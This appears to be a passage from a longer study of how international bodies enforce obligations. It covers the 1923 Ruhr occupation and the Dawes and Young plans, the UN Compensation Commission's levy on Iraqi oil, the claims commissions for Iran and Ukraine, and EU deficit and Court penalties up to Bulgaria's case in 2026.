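The allied prime ministers met in Paris in the first week of January 1923 and failed to agree. Britain proposed a four-year pause in reparation payments. France would accept a two-year pause if the creditors took over German assets yielding a billion gold marks a year. An appendix to *The reparation problem, 1918-1924* shows that Britain offered to ease its allies' war debts to Britain if they dropped proposals for seizing assets and for sanctions outside the British plan. France rejected the plan.

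On 9 January the Commission found Germany in default a second time, on coal, with Britain again voting against. French and Belgian troops entered the Ruhr two days later. On 13 January the Commission gave Germany two more weeks to pay 500 million marks, so it was still granting time after two of its members had begun to punish Germany.

The chronology in *The reparation problem, 1918-1924* records that the German government announced on 14 January that it would suspend deliveries and cash payments to France and Belgium, the two states taking part in the occupation. Workers and officials in the Ruhr refused to cooperate with the occupiers, a policy known as passive resistance, and the government supported the strikers. Germany was thus both openly refusing to comply and retaliating. The choice of targets suggests that it was reacting largely to action by individual members, because it had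 not suspended deliveries or payments to particular creditors when the Commission declared defaults in 1920 and 1921.

The Commission then found Germany in default on other deliveries on 16 January, and in general default towards France and Belgium on 26 January. The 26 January finding rested on the German note of 14 January, so it concerned a breach that the sanction had provoked. A body that counts its findings to measure how badly a state behaves should leave such findings out. Otherwise it will treat the effects of its members' sanctions as evidence that the sanctions were needed.

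### What the occupation brought in

Germany had stopped paying voluntarily, and the Commission controlled no German revenue comparable to the revenue that later financed the UN Compensation Commission, so the occupiers had to seize goods and taxes on the spot. The US State Department puts the proceeds at 928 million gold marks, of which 504 million came from seizures and 424 million was cash. The reduced programme for 1922 had called for 2,170 million, although Germany did not deliver all of it.

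Estimates differ on whether the occupation made a profit after the expense of the troops, engineers and railwaymen who carried it out. The historian Sally Marks concluded that it did for France and Belgium. If she is right, the occupation succeeded as debt collection on a modest scale, but a creditor that wants payments for thirty years needs the cooperation of the debtor's own tax offices and railways.

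Germany's costs were far higher. The government financed the resistance largely by printing money, and the occupation and the resistance together turned a severe inflation into a complete collapse of the currency. In the first ten months of 1924 a dollar cost, on average, about a trillion times its pre-war price in marks. The mark was already falling before the occupation. The dollar had risen from 180 marks in January 1922 to above 300 by early April, nine months before soldiers entered the Ruhr, and the Committee of Guarantees had found a budget deficit of 96 billion paper marks in the autumn of 1921.

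The German government called off passive resistance in September 1923 and then negotiated a new settlement, so a defender of the occupation can argue that force eventually worked. But France did not get the guarantees it had asked for in Paris, and it later accepted limits on its power to carry out another occupation.

### Could a member act alone?

France justified the occupation by citing the words "such other measures" in paragraph 18, which Premier Raymond Poincaré called as broad as possible. If he was right, any creditor could choose its own sanction once the Commission had found a default.

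The fullest contemporary analysis is *The Legality of the Occupation of the Ruhr*, by the international lawyer Arnold McNair. He took the word "respective" to refer to the governments of the "interested Powers" that had received notice of the default, which were Britain, France, Italy and Belgium. The treaty did not allow a majority of them to decide, so all four had to agree on the measures, and Britain had not agreed. McNair also thought that the Allies had to carry out any measures through a common organ. As a precedent he cited Romania, which the Allied Supreme Council reprimanded after it began collecting its own reparation from Hungary in 1919.

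McNair then asked whether "other measures" could include occupying territory. Many critics of France relied on a rule of English law under which general words that follow a specific list cover only things of the same kind. Paragraph 18 lists economic and financial measures, so under this rule "other measures" would exclude sending soldiers. McNair thought this argument was too hasty, because English courts apply the rule only where the context supports it and an international tribunal might not apply it at all. He preferred to read the treaty as a whole. Articles 428 to 430 deal with military occupation as a guarantee of performance, and they limit it to the bridgeheads and German territory west of the Rhine, whereas the Ruhr lies east of the river.

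The American lawyer George Finch defended the French position. He argued that such a narrow reading would defeat the purpose of the treaty, because occupying the Rhineland had not made Germany pay what it owed. McNair answered that Finch was assuming what he needed to prove, which was that occupying the Ruhr was the best way to get paid.

Britain was badly placed to complain, because it had helped to occupy the three towns in March 1921 and had joined the threat to occupy the Ruhr in May. In May 1922, Austen Chamberlain had also told the House of Commons that paragraph 18 gave individual governments "the right to take action independently", provided the action was of the economic and financial kind or otherwise proper for a government to take by itself (Hansard, 1922). McNair concluded that these inconsistencies seriously weakened Britain's case against France but not Germany's, since Germany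 had protested at the earlier occupations.

The text supports McNair's argument about territory better than the opposing one. It would be odd for negotiators to set detailed limits on one occupation and then allow unlimited occupation through a vague phrase in an annex. His claim that all four governments had to agree is weaker, because "respective Governments" can naturally mean each government separately, as British ministers had thought before the quarrel.

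For drafters, the more useful lesson is that nobody could settle the question in time. Bradbury told the Commission on 26 December that only a unanimous interpretation by the delegates could fix the meaning of paragraph 18. Louis Barthou, the French chairman, replied that the Commission had no authority to interpret it, and the question was left unresolved. Because interpretation required unanimity, a government that benefited from the doubt could preserve it by voting no. In 1921 the Allies had agreed on an amendment to send such disputes to an arbitrator, but it also required the delegates' unanimous consent and did not come into force until November 1924.

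Under a safeguard already in force, if delegates disagreed about whether a question needed unanimity and their governments could not settle it, an impartial person had to decide at once. McNair was surprised that Bradbury did not use this safeguard by claiming that the second timber vote was really about the meaning of "default". *The Question As to the Legality of the Ruhr Occupation* (1924), which also held the occupation unlawful, disagreed and accepted that the majority was sufficient. It argued that Bradbury's dissent gave the other governments an extra reason to apply only sanctions that the treaty clearly allowed. Its notes add that Italy, which had sent a few engineers, withdrew them after realising that the occupation was more than an economic measure.

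### What the creditors changed in 1924 and 1930

In November 1923 the Commission appointed a committee of experts under the American banker Charles Dawes to propose a solution. The Dawes Plan of April 1924 set a new scale of payments and provided for a foreign loan of 800 million gold marks. The committee declined to discuss political penalties, but it warned that its forecasts were based on foreign interference with the German economy ending. It also thought the creditors should reimpose their measures only after a "flagrant failure" to carry out the plan.

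The creditors wrote these ideas into the *Inter-Allied Agreement, signed at London, August 30, 1924* (US State Department text). An American citizen joined the Commission and could vote on anything that concerned the plan. If the Commission decided by majority whether Germany was in default, any delegate who had taken part could appeal within eight days to three independent arbitrators, whose president had to be American. The creditors also promised not to impose sanctions under paragraph 18 unless this procedure had ended in a finding of flagrant failure. After such a finding, they would "confer at once" on what to do. Disputes among them about these promises would go to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice.

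These rules covered how to find a breach much more thoroughly than how to respond to one. Under them, Bradbury could have appealed the timber decision, and France could not have entered the Ruhr while the appeal was pending. But the governments promised to confer, not to agree, and they expressly kept all existing rights that the agreement did not limit. If the talks failed, a government might still have claimed the right to act alone, although another creditor could then have taken it to court.

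Germany also had no right to appeal. The Foreign Office's *Treaty Series No. 36 (1924)* lists four agreements signed in London that day. Germany was a party to two of them, but not to the two that limited sanctions and changed the Commission's procedure. It depended on a creditor to appeal on its behalf.

The next settlement went further. In 1929 a second committee of experts, under the American businessman Owen Young, proposed lower payments on a fixed schedule. The governments adopted the plan at The Hague in January 1930, and the US State Department's *Agreement regarding the complete and final settlement of the question of reparations* (1930) ended the Commission's dealings with Germany. Ordinary disputes would go to a tribunal of five, made up of an American chairman, two members from states that had been neutral in the war, one German and one member from a creditor state. Germany alone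 could decide whether to postpone the postponable part of each annual payment.

The creditors provided for one extreme case, in which a German government seemed determined to destroy the plan. They would first ask the Permanent Court whether that government had committed acts revealing this intention. If the Court said yes, the creditors could "resume their full liberty of action". Germany agreed in advance that this would be legitimate.

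| | Versailles, 1919 | London, 1924 | The Hague, 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach that allowed sanctions | Voluntary default on a reparation duty | Flagrant failure to carry out the Dawes Plan | Acts revealing a determination to destroy the Young Plan |
| Who found it | The Commission, by majority | The Commission, with an American voting and an appeal to arbitrators | The Permanent Court |
| Who chose the response | "The respective Governments" | The creditors, after conferring | The creditor or creditors concerned |
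| Germany's position | A hearing | A hearing, with no appeal of its own | A party to the agreement, accepting the Court's decision |

From one settlement to the next, the breach that justified sanctions became graver, and the body that decided whether it had occurred became more independent. The choice of response changed less. Once the Court had ruled against Germany, the Hague text again allowed one creditor to act alone, with no limit on what it might do. That may be acceptable when the breach is so extreme that few would expect the other creditors to object. For ordinary breaches, a drafter would need a rule for choosing a joint response when the members disagree, which the creditors never wrote.

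### Could Germany pay?

Germany's payments improved under the new rules. It made its annual payments under the Dawes Plan on schedule as they rose from 1 billion gold marks in the first year to 2.5 billion in the fifth, and the Commission never had to declare a default under the amended procedure. The Young Plan did not last as long. In June 1931, with German banks failing, President Herbert Hoover proposed that governments suspend reparations and war debts for a year. In July 1932 the creditors agreed at Lausanne to give up reparations in return for a final sum of 3 billion marks, which Germany never paid. No creditor asked the Permanent Court for a ruling.

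The lesson for sanctions depends on why Germany fell behind on reparations before 1924. John Maynard Keynes, who had helped to draft the reparation clauses in Paris, argued in 1919 that the demands were far beyond Germany's capacity. If he was right, the occupation of the Ruhr punished Germany for missing demands it could not meet. Changing the Commission's membership would not have produced the money, though an independent body might have refused to call the shortfall voluntary.

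Several later historians have argued that Germany could have paid but did not want to. Marks stressed that the C bonds were largely for show, meant to convince the French and British publics that Germany would pay more than their governments expected. She put the true bill at 50 billion, which she thought a determined German government could have paid. Marc Trachtenberg found French policy more moderate than its reputation and thought the main obstacle was political resistance in Germany to paying. Stephen Schuker calculated that, over the whole interwar period, Germany received more foreign capital than it paid in reparations. Because Germany later defaulted on much of that borrowing, he concluded that American lenders had in effect paid reparations to Germany.

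The timber case is easier to judge than the whole debt because Germany had forests and did not need foreign currency to cut wood. It delivered nearly two-thirds of the sawn timber but only a third of the poles, which suggests poor organisation or low priority more than physical inability. Some penalty was therefore defensible, and the clause about extra cash already gave the Commission one. But the shortfall did not make the occupation a sensible response, even if Germany was shirking.

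Both sides of the debate nevertheless support similar rules. Germany needed an independent finding to protect it from punishment if it could not pay. If it was able but unwilling to pay, the creditors needed to agree, because an open split between them encouraged it to hold out. Historians who think Germany was unwilling could fairly object that appeal procedures also give such a debtor time, and that in 1921 a short ultimatum worked better than long deliberation had.

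### Loans, lower payments or weaker sanctions

Limits on sanctions were one of several changes in 1924, and the others may explain the payments better. Germany had a stable currency again, and it owed 1 billion marks in the first year instead of the 2 billion plus 26 percent of its exports that the 1921 schedule required. A document printed for the US Congress described Germany as virtually in receivership and said the Dawes Plan's payments were "designed to represent Germany's capacity to pay". Most of the first year's billion came from the Dawes loan, and in the following years American and other foreign investors lent heavily to German cities and companies.

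The economic historian Albrecht Ritschl attributes this lending to the order in which creditors could expect to be paid. The Dawes Plan stopped the transfer of reparations abroad if it would endanger the currency. Private lenders could therefore expect to be paid before reparations when foreign exchange ran short, so they lent freely, and Germany used their money to keep up its payments. The Young Plan removed most of this protection, and lenders became more cautious just before the Depression. On this account, Germany's payments depended on its ability to borrow rather than on the rules on sanctions.

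The timing fits Ritschl's explanation well. The limits on sanctions were tighter in 1930 than in 1924, yet payments ended the following year. If Germany had paid mainly out of respect for an independent procedure, payments would probably have lasted a little longer. Lower demands clearly mattered as well. In 1922 a committee of bankers had concluded that nobody would lend to Germany on a useful scale under the existing schedule of payments.

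Yet the loans and the limits on sanctions were connected, because the limits made it easier for Germany to borrow the money it paid its creditors. Investors had little reason to lend to a country whose main industrial region a single creditor might occupy the next time timber deliveries fell short. In the London agreement, the creditors therefore promised to protect the securities behind the Dawes loan if they ever imposed sanctions, and to give the loan first claim on any money the sanctions raised. They also described themselves as trustees for the lenders.

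The record therefore does not show that weaker sanctions caused Germany to pay, but Germany did pay in full for five years under enforcement rules that made punishment slower and harder to impose. A creditor who believed only in the threat of occupation would not have predicted this. The evidence on who should answer a breach is more direct, because the joint threat of May 1921 and the divided action of January 1923 concerned the same debtor, industrial region and treaty paragraph. But the demands differed, since in 1921 Germany could avoid the penalty by signing a promise, while in 1923 the creditors wanted coal and timber.

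## Collecting reparations from assets already held

Germany's creditors had to wait for German ministries to hand over money and goods, and could only punish Germany afterwards if it fell short. An international body can rely less on the debtor's cooperation by taking payment from money the debtor does not control, such as a bank account abroad or a share of its export earnings. Nobody then has to agree on a sanction each time a payment falls due. The UN Compensation Commission made Iraq pay for its 1990 invasion of Kuwait this way. Claimants received about $52 billion, but more than five years passed before Iraq sold any oil on the UN's terms.

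### How the Iraqi fund worked

In April 1991, after a coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, *United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms of a formal cease-fire. It reaffirmed that Iraq was liable for any direct loss or damage the invasion had caused to foreign governments, nationals and companies. It also created a fund to pay claims, a commission to run the fund, and a levy on Iraq's oil exports to finance it. The cease-fire took effect only when Iraq accepted these terms, so Iraq consented, but with its army defeated and a trade embargo in place.

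The resolution required the Secretary-General to consider the needs of the Iraqi people and the country's capacity to pay when he proposed a maximum rate. He suggested 30 percent of the value of oil exports, and the Council endorsed that figure. Under a percentage levy, the payment falls with the oil price, so a year of low prices does not put the debtor in default. The claimants bear the risk instead, since they may have to wait longer for their money.

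*Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council* (Gaffey, 2022), which contains the Commission's final report, describes how the Commission handled claims. Panels of independent experts examined them and recommended awards to the Governing Council, on which each current member of the Security Council had a seat. Kuwait, by far the largest claimant, had no seat by right, whereas France had a permanent vote on the Reparation Commission. The panels decided whether the claimant had suffered a loss, whether the invasion had directly caused it, and how much it was worth. They did not reconsider Iraq's liability.

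Iraq could comment on the issues that claims raised, and in large or complex cases a panel could invite it to make written submissions and attend hearings. The Fund gave Iraq $14 million in technical assistance to contest environmental claims. But nobody could appeal against an award.

Claimants filed almost 2.7 million claims for a total of $352 billion. By 2005 the Commission had awarded about 1.5 million claimants $52.4 billion, or 15 percent of the total claimed. It cut environmental claims even more, from about $85 billion to $5.3 billion. This suggests that the panels did more than approve what the victors' side requested, although claimants who expect cuts may also ask for too much.

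The Commission gave priority to individuals. People who had fled Iraq or Kuwait could claim a fixed $2,500, or $5,000 for a family, and the Commission checked these claims in bulk. It later found about $83 million in duplicate and excessive awards, a small share of the total.

### Iraq's refusal to sell oil

A share of Iraq's oil revenue could not fund compensation unless Iraq sold oil. The embargo of August 1990 barred other countries from buying it, and under Resolution 687 the ban was to stay in place until the Council agreed that Iraq had met its disarmament obligations. In August and September 1991 the Council offered an exception in Resolutions 706 and 712, which would let Iraq sell $1.6 billion of oil over six months if the proceeds went into an escrow account, from which the UN would release money only for agreed purposes. After the 30 percent for compensation and deductions for weapons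 inspections and other UN costs, an estimated $930 million would have been left for humanitarian supplies.

Iraq rejected the offer as an infringement of its sovereignty, according to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, says Saddam Hussein also did not want the UN to monitor revenue he would rather have spent on things such as arms. In October 1992 the Council instead used Resolution 778 to tell other governments holding the proceeds of earlier Iraqi oil sales to transfer them to the escrow account.

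The Council tried again in April 1995 with Resolution 986, which allowed oil sales of $1 billion every 90 days. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Allows Limited Sales of Iraqi Oil* (1995) reported that Baghdad accused the resolution of "shackling the future of our people". Iraq did not sign a memorandum on implementing it until May 1996. According to the United Nations' *Press Briefing by UN Legal Counsel on 'Oil-for-Food' Agreement* (1996), the Secretary-General would choose the banks for the escrow account, and the oil would leave through two outlets, a pipeline across Turkey and a terminal on the Gulf. This made the exports far easier for outsiders to count than those of an industrial economy. ReliefWeb (1999) dates the first shipment to 10 December 1996.

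The delay mainly hurt Iraqi civilians, who were short of food and essential medicines, as the UN Office of the Iraq Programme records. The claimants also had to wait. A levy puts little pressure on a government that can shift the hardship of refusing onto its own population.

Iraq could still interfere with the levy once sales had begun. *Iraq Agrees to Resume Oil-for-Food Program* (Los Angeles Times, 2001) reports that Iraq stopped exporting for a month in June 2001 to protest against a British and American plan to overhaul the sanctions. Iraq also moved from open refusal to concealed defection by taking illegal surcharges from oil buyers and kickbacks from suppliers, which the Independent Inquiry Committee, set up to examine the programme, later investigated. Surcharges paid directly to Baghdad never reached the escrow account, so the Fund received no share of them.

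### Lower rates and the last payment

The rate fell as Iraq's circumstances changed. The table follows the account in Gaffey's letter.

| Period | Share of oil proceeds owed to the Fund | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 to 2000 | 30% | Original ceiling, though sales began only in December 1996 |
| 2000 to 2003 | 25% | More money for humanitarian needs |
| 2003 to 2014 | 5% | End of the main sanctions after Saddam Hussein's fall |
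| December 2014 to end of 2017 | None | War against Islamic State |
| 2018 | 0.5% | Iraq's proposal to resume |
| 2019 | 1.5% | Same proposal |
| 2020 to 2022 | 3% | Same proposal |

In 2003 the Security Council made the 5 percent levy binding on any future Iraqi government, unless that government and the Governing Council agreed otherwise. The lower rate hurt claimants less than might be expected. By 2005 the Fund's income was higher than the Commission had expected, and by 2009 only nine claims had not been fully paid.

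In December 2014 Iraq asked to postpone its deposits for a year because of the cost of fighting Islamic State. Kuwait supported the request, and the Governing Council granted it and two further one-year extensions. Iraq then proposed a schedule for resuming payment, which Kuwait accepted in 2017. The Commission paid the last instalment, of $629,324,488, on 13 January 2022. The Security Council confirmed the following month that the Commission had fulfilled its mandate (United Nations, 2022).

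The Commission paid claimants all it had awarded except about $50 million, which it could not pay mainly because it had not located some claimants in time. But in 2005 the Governing Council in effect ruled out interest, largely for lack of funds, so the final payments in 2022 were worth much less than the same amounts lost in 1990.

These final years look more like compliance than the 1990s do. Iraq's government, which had not ordered the invasion, asked for permission to pause payments and then proposed a plan to resume them. But binding Security Council resolutions still required Iraq to pay, and it probably also wanted better relations with Kuwait, so the case cannot show how long it would have paid without that outside pressure.

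### Iran's account and two unpaid awards

From the start, the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal had money set aside to pay awards. In January 1981, the Algiers Declarations ended the crisis in which Iran had held American diplomats hostage, and released Iranian assets that the United States had frozen. Iran agreed that $1 billion of those assets would go into a security account at a Dutch bank to pay American claimants. Whenever the balance fell below $500 million, Iran had to refill it. Iran and the United States each appointed three of the nine judges, and those six chose the other three.

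American claimants have received roughly $2.5 billion through the Tribunal, well above the original deposit. After consenting to that deposit, Iran had to cooperate again each time the account needed refilling. It did so for about a decade, but from the early 1990s it let the balance stay below the minimum. In 2000 the Tribunal held that Iran was in breach of its duty to refill the account. By then the Tribunal had dealt with most of the private claims, so the shortfall mattered less than it would have earlier.

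The Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission had no such account. The two countries set it up in their peace agreement of December 2000, after a war that began in 1998. In August 2009 the commission awarded about $174 million to Ethiopia and $164 million to Eritrea. Neither government is known to have paid.

The size of the two awards, as well as the missing fund, may help explain the difference. The awards nearly cancelled out, so a net settlement would have moved only about $10 million from Eritrea to Ethiopia. Neither government had much to gain from pressing for payment, and relations remained hostile for years. A fund would have protected the individual victims better, but the two governments would have had to find the money for it first.

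### Ukraine's claims and the missing fund

The bodies for Ukraine have made the most progress on work that does not need Russian money. In 2023 the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the European Union, created a Register of Damage for losses from Russia's full-scale invasion. The Register has accepted claims since April 2024. UNN's *Международный Реестр ущерба открыл для подачи все 43 категории заявлений* (2026) reported at the end of September 2026 that all 43 categories of claim were open, and that the Register had received 195,000 claims and entered more than 65,000. Cunningham's *Ukrainians counting the cost of war* (2026) put the number received by 21 November at 210,000. Entry means that a claim meets the conditions for admission, but does not guarantee compensation.

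A separate commission will decide how much each claim is worth. Its founding treaty, the Council of Europe's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2025), covers losses from 24 February 2022 onwards and makes the awards final. The commission will start from the position that Russia is responsible, as was done with Iraq. But Russia has not accepted responsibility, and it can veto any Security Council attempt to impose a levy like the one Iraq faced.

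The treaty needs 25 ratifications and enough promised funding to take effect. It had 11 ratifications in December 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Реєстр збитків від агресії РФ* (2026). A preparatory committee met in The Hague in November 2026 to discuss draft rules, a budget and members' contributions.

The commission will have no power to collect what it awards. The British Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *Explanatory Memorandum on Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* says that members will pay the running costs, while Russia is expected to pay the compensation. Russia may join only if it accepts responsibility, agrees to fund the awards and reimburses the members for what they have already spent. The treaty would end automatically if membership fell below 25 or the members could not secure adequate financing. The Iraqi commission was at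 less risk of losing its funding because the oil levy covered its administrative costs, which came to $426 million over three decades.

The treaty mentions a compensation fund as a possible later step. As of September 2026, nobody had created one, and work on possible sources of money was continuing, according to IRTAFAX's *Нідерланди ратифікували конвенцію про компенсаційну комісію для України* (2026).

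The obvious source is the roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves that Western governments immobilised in 2022, most of it in the European Union. Russia cannot use the money, but immobilising it gave no one else the right to spend it. Supporters of confiscation argue that Russia already owes reparations, so taking the reserves would only enforce that debt. Opponents reply that international law protects a central bank's property abroad, and that a countermeasure should be reversible, which a payment to victims is not. In December 2025 EU leaders put aside a plan to lend Ukraine money against the reserves and agreed to borrow €90 billion on the EU's own credit.

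Iraq and Iran both agreed, though grudgingly, to the arrangements that used their money to pay compensation. Russia might agree to a settlement like Iran's, in which Iran recovered some of its frozen assets by setting others aside for claimants. It would do so only if it wanted its reserves back, or an end to sanctions, more than it objected to paying.

### Collection and compliance

When a bank deducts money from a state's account, the claimant is paid whether or not the state has changed its behaviour. The method therefore suits debts, but an escrow account cannot stop a government from enriching uranium or make it admit an inspector. These cases also do not show that a fund deters wrongdoing, because in each of them the parties arranged payment after the harm had occurred.

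Iraq and Iran were also unusual debtors. Iraq had lost a war and could not legally export without the Council's permission, and Iran had billions of dollars within reach of American courts and officials. A collecting body would have much less to collect from a state that keeps its reserves at home and sells to friendly buyers. The German case shows that defeat alone is not enough to secure payment.

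A treaty could still use the method for obligations unrelated to debt by asking members to pay a deposit in advance, which they would lose if found in breach. In the earlier deterrence model, with a 5 percent chance of a wrong finding and an even chance that the members would act, the sanction had to be about 109 units. If the body already holds the money and must take it after a finding, a sanction of about 55 is enough, and an innocent member's expected loss stays a little under 3. Leaving would not help a guilty member as long as the treaty keeps the deposit available for breaches committed before withdrawal.

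The penalty also cannot exceed the deposit. A deposit of 55 will not deter a breach worth 100 to the member, and a government that expects to want to commit such a breach will be reluctant to deposit more. After a first forfeiture, the body would depend on the member to refill the account, which Iran eventually stopped doing.

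## Choosing between automatic and discretionary penalties

A deposit makes a penalty easy to collect, but someone still has to decide whether the member loses the deposit. A mandate can make the penalty discretionary, which means a political body must vote to impose it, or automatic, which means it follows from a finding of breach unless a vote stops it. Governments are reluctant to vote for penalties against a powerful member whose support they will need later. An automatic penalty reduces that problem, but it may hit a country in a recession or a new government trying to correct its predecessor's breach. The European Union (EU) has used both kinds against its members, and it made its deficit penalties more automatic after France and Germany escaped them.

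### The excessive deficit procedure

EU members agree to keep their yearly budget deficits within 3 percent of GDP and to hold public debt below 60 percent or bring it down. The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitors them, and the Council, in which national ministers vote, decides what to do about breaches. The procedure has five main steps:

1. The Commission reports on a member that has exceeded a limit or is about to.
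2. The Council decides whether the member has an excessive deficit.
3. The Council recommends how to correct it and by when. The member then has six months to act, according to the Council of the EU's *Excessive deficit procedure*.
4. If the member does too little, the Council can find that it has taken no effective action.
5. The Council can then order specific measures and fine the member, but only if the member uses the euro. Any member may also lose some EU funds.

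When the euro began in 1999, ministers had to vote in favour of every step in the penalty process after the first. The penalty started as a deposit, which could later become a fine, and could reach 0.5 percent of GDP in a year, or more than €10 billion for Germany.

By November 2003, France and Germany were both heading for a second year above the 3 percent deficit limit. The Commission asked the Council to find that they had done too little and to order further cuts. Each country could vote on the other's case but not on its own. The proposals fell short of the required two-thirds majority, and the ministers held both procedures "in abeyance" in return for promises of lower deficits.

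The Commission took the Council to the EU's Court of Justice, which annulled the ministers' conclusions on France and Germany in July 2004. The Court accepted that the Council might not find a majority for a penalty. But it held that ministers could not replace the treaty's procedure with their own, or change their earlier recommendations without a Commission proposal. Still, the Court could not force ministers to vote for a penalty. In 2005 the governments loosened the rules by extending deadlines and adding exceptions, and neither country ever paid a fine.

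The ministers had an economic argument against fining Germany as well as a political one. The German economy was stagnating in 2003, and a fine of several billion euros would have increased the deficit it was meant to reduce. But they would have found that argument harder to make for a small country with no ally in the same position.

### Reversing the vote

After the Greek debt crisis, the EU changed how it votes on fines for euro members. Since the end of 2011, a fine that the Commission recommends stands unless a qualified majority of the Council rejects it within ten days. A qualified majority means at least 55 percent of the voting states, representing at least 65 percent of their population.

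Bulgaria joined the euro in January 2026, so the 20 other euro members would vote on fining it. If the fine needed a majority in favour, meaning 11 of those states with 65 percent of their combined population, Germany, France and one other state could block it, because Germany and France together have over 40 percent of the population. Under the reverse rule, the fine stands unless the same majority votes against it, so those three states could make sure that it stands.

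But the reverse rule covered only the fine. The EU treaty still required an ordinary vote to find that a member had taken no effective action. In a separate treaty in 2012, euro governments promised to support the Commission's proposals at the earlier stages unless a majority of those governments opposed them, which narrowed the gap without amending the EU treaty.

In the first real cases, in July 2016, the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action on their deficits. This obliged the Commission to propose fines of up to 0.2 percent of GDP, or about €2.2 billion for Spain. The rules allowed a lower amount if the state gave good reasons, and the Commission recommended zero, citing the difficult economic conditions and both governments' reforms. The Council did not change the recommendation. In May 2016 the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had answered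 "because it is France" when a journalist asked why the country had been given leeway on its deficit.

The 2011 reform moved much of the discretion from the ministers to the Commission, which also has to work with the governments it supervises. The decision to cancel Portugal's fine was not obviously wrong, since the country's deficit fell to about 2 percent of GDP in 2016 and the Council closed the deficit procedure against it in 2017. A fine would have taken money from a government that was already correcting the breach, though the threat of one may have helped.

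In 2024 the EU reduced the fines, partly because it hoped smaller ones would be easier to impose. The maximum is now 0.05 percent of GDP every six months. The EU also now judges governments mainly on how fast their net spending grows, which excludes interest payments and some other items governments do not control. This makes a breach easier to attribute to a government's own decisions.

### Bulgaria and the first deficit fine

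No state had been fined for its deficit by early December 2026, but Bulgaria was close. Fakti's *EC recommends a fine for Bulgaria over excessive deficit* reports that the Council opened a procedure in July 2026 and told Bulgaria to limit the growth of its net spending to 4.2 percent. Estimates of the actual growth range from 10.1 to 10.7 percent. In November the Commission recommended a fine of 0.02 percent of GDP, about €25 million, and ministers were due to decide on 11 December. The Bulgarian news site Vesti adds in *Европейската комисия затяга мерките срещу България заради дефицита* (2026) that the fine would recur every six months and could rise to the maximum if Bulgaria still did not act.

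The EU has fined two members for misreporting their public finances. Spain paid €18.9 million over hidden health spending in the region of Valencia, and Austria paid €26.8 million over the accounts of the state of Salzburg. Auditors could establish that the figures were false, so governments had less to dispute than they do in deficit cases.

Bulgaria's prime minister, Rumen Radev, called the proposed fine unfair because other countries in the procedure were also failing to reduce their deficits, according to The Sofia Globe's *PM Radev says EC’s proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit* (2026). Ten countries were in the procedure, and The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages* lists eight whose cases the Commission had put on hold, including France and Italy. But the spending figures weaken his complaint. In June 2026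 the Commission expected French spending to grow by 1.4 percent against a limit of 1.2 percent, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries*, whereas Bulgaria exceeded its limit by about six percentage points. Still, the EU has yet to show that it would fine a large member for a breach as big as Bulgaria's.

The fine would cost Bulgaria little. The Commission forecasts a deficit of 5 percent of GDP, so the fine would equal a hundredth of the amount above the 3 percent limit. The possible loss of EU funds matters more, and Romania's case suggests that it can prompt a government to act without a fine. In June 2025 the Council of the EU found that Romania had taken no effective action, according to its *Ecofin report to the European Council on an Article 126(8) Decision* (2025). Romania then raised taxes, and by November the Commission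 had put the procedure in abeyance. Romania Insider's *EC certifies Romania as fiscally compliant, despite prolonged uncertainty* (2025) reported that the finance minister welcomed this as confirmation that Romania no longer risked losing EU money. But Romania also faced high borrowing costs, which would have pushed any government towards the same measures.

### Penalties set by the EU Court

For most other breaches of EU law, judges rather than ministers decide the penalty. The Commission first asks the Court to rule that a member has broken the law. If the member ignores that judgment, the Commission can return to the Court and ask for a lump sum, a daily penalty until the member complies, or both.

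The Commission calculates the penalty it proposes by multiplying a base amount by factors for seriousness (1 to 20), duration (1 to 3) and ability to pay (based mainly on GDP). The judges can choose a different figure. They can also impose a daily penalty on a state that disobeys a temporary order while a case is running. If the state does not pay, the Commission deducts the money from EU funds due to that state.

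Tallberg (2002) argues in *Paths to Compliance* that the EU's system works because it combines enforcement with the help and dialogue that the managerial approach favours. The EU pays some of the costs of adjusting to its rules, gives new members extra time, and publishes guidance on unclear provisions. The Commission talks informally with a government before it opens a case, which clears up many misunderstandings. If the breach continues, the Commission increases the pressure through formal letters, publicity, a court case and finally a penalty.

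His figures show that few disputes ended in a penalty. Between 1978 and 2000, the Commission opened 15,577 formal cases against the twelve older members. Only 38 percent reached its second formal warning, and 11 percent went to the Court. The power to seek penalties took effect in 1993, and by the end of 2000 the Commission had proposed them in 21 cases, ranging from €6,000 to €264,000 a day. The Court had to impose only one, on Greece, for dumping waste in Crete.

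Tallberg also compares the years before and after 1993. Before then, the only response to a disregarded judgment was another lawsuit. Management alone was not enough to make some governments comply, and the number of unimplemented judgments grew. Penalties helped reduce that backlog, and the cases settled included a French one with an eleven-year-old judgment.

Other breaches had little to do with a lack of pressure. In 1996 the Commission opened 290 cases against Finland, largely because the self-governing Åland Islands had to pass their own versions of EU laws. A fine would have done little to speed up the Åland parliament, but the number of cases fell to 44 in 1999 after Finland found a way to deal with the problem. Spain resisted air pollution rules modelled on German practice because upgrading its own system would have been expensive, and advice alone would not have reduced that cost.

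The evidence is good but does not isolate the effect of penalties. Most cases concerned governments that were late in passing a law, and many would have passed it eventually without a threat. Tallberg concludes that violations in the EU seldom last long. That was a fair reading of cases up to 2000, but Poland and Hungary later defied the Court over policies central to their governments' programmes.

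### Poland and Hungary

In May 2021 the Court ordered Poland to stop digging at Turów, a coal mine near the Czech border, while it considered a Czech complaint about groundwater. Poland kept the mine open, and in September the Court imposed a penalty of €500,000 a day. The government refused to pay, so the Commission deducted about €68 million from Poland's EU funds. In February 2022 Poland settled with the Czech Republic, agreeing to pay €45 million and take measures to protect the groundwater. The penalty may have encouraged the settlement, but Poland never obeyed the order to stop digging.

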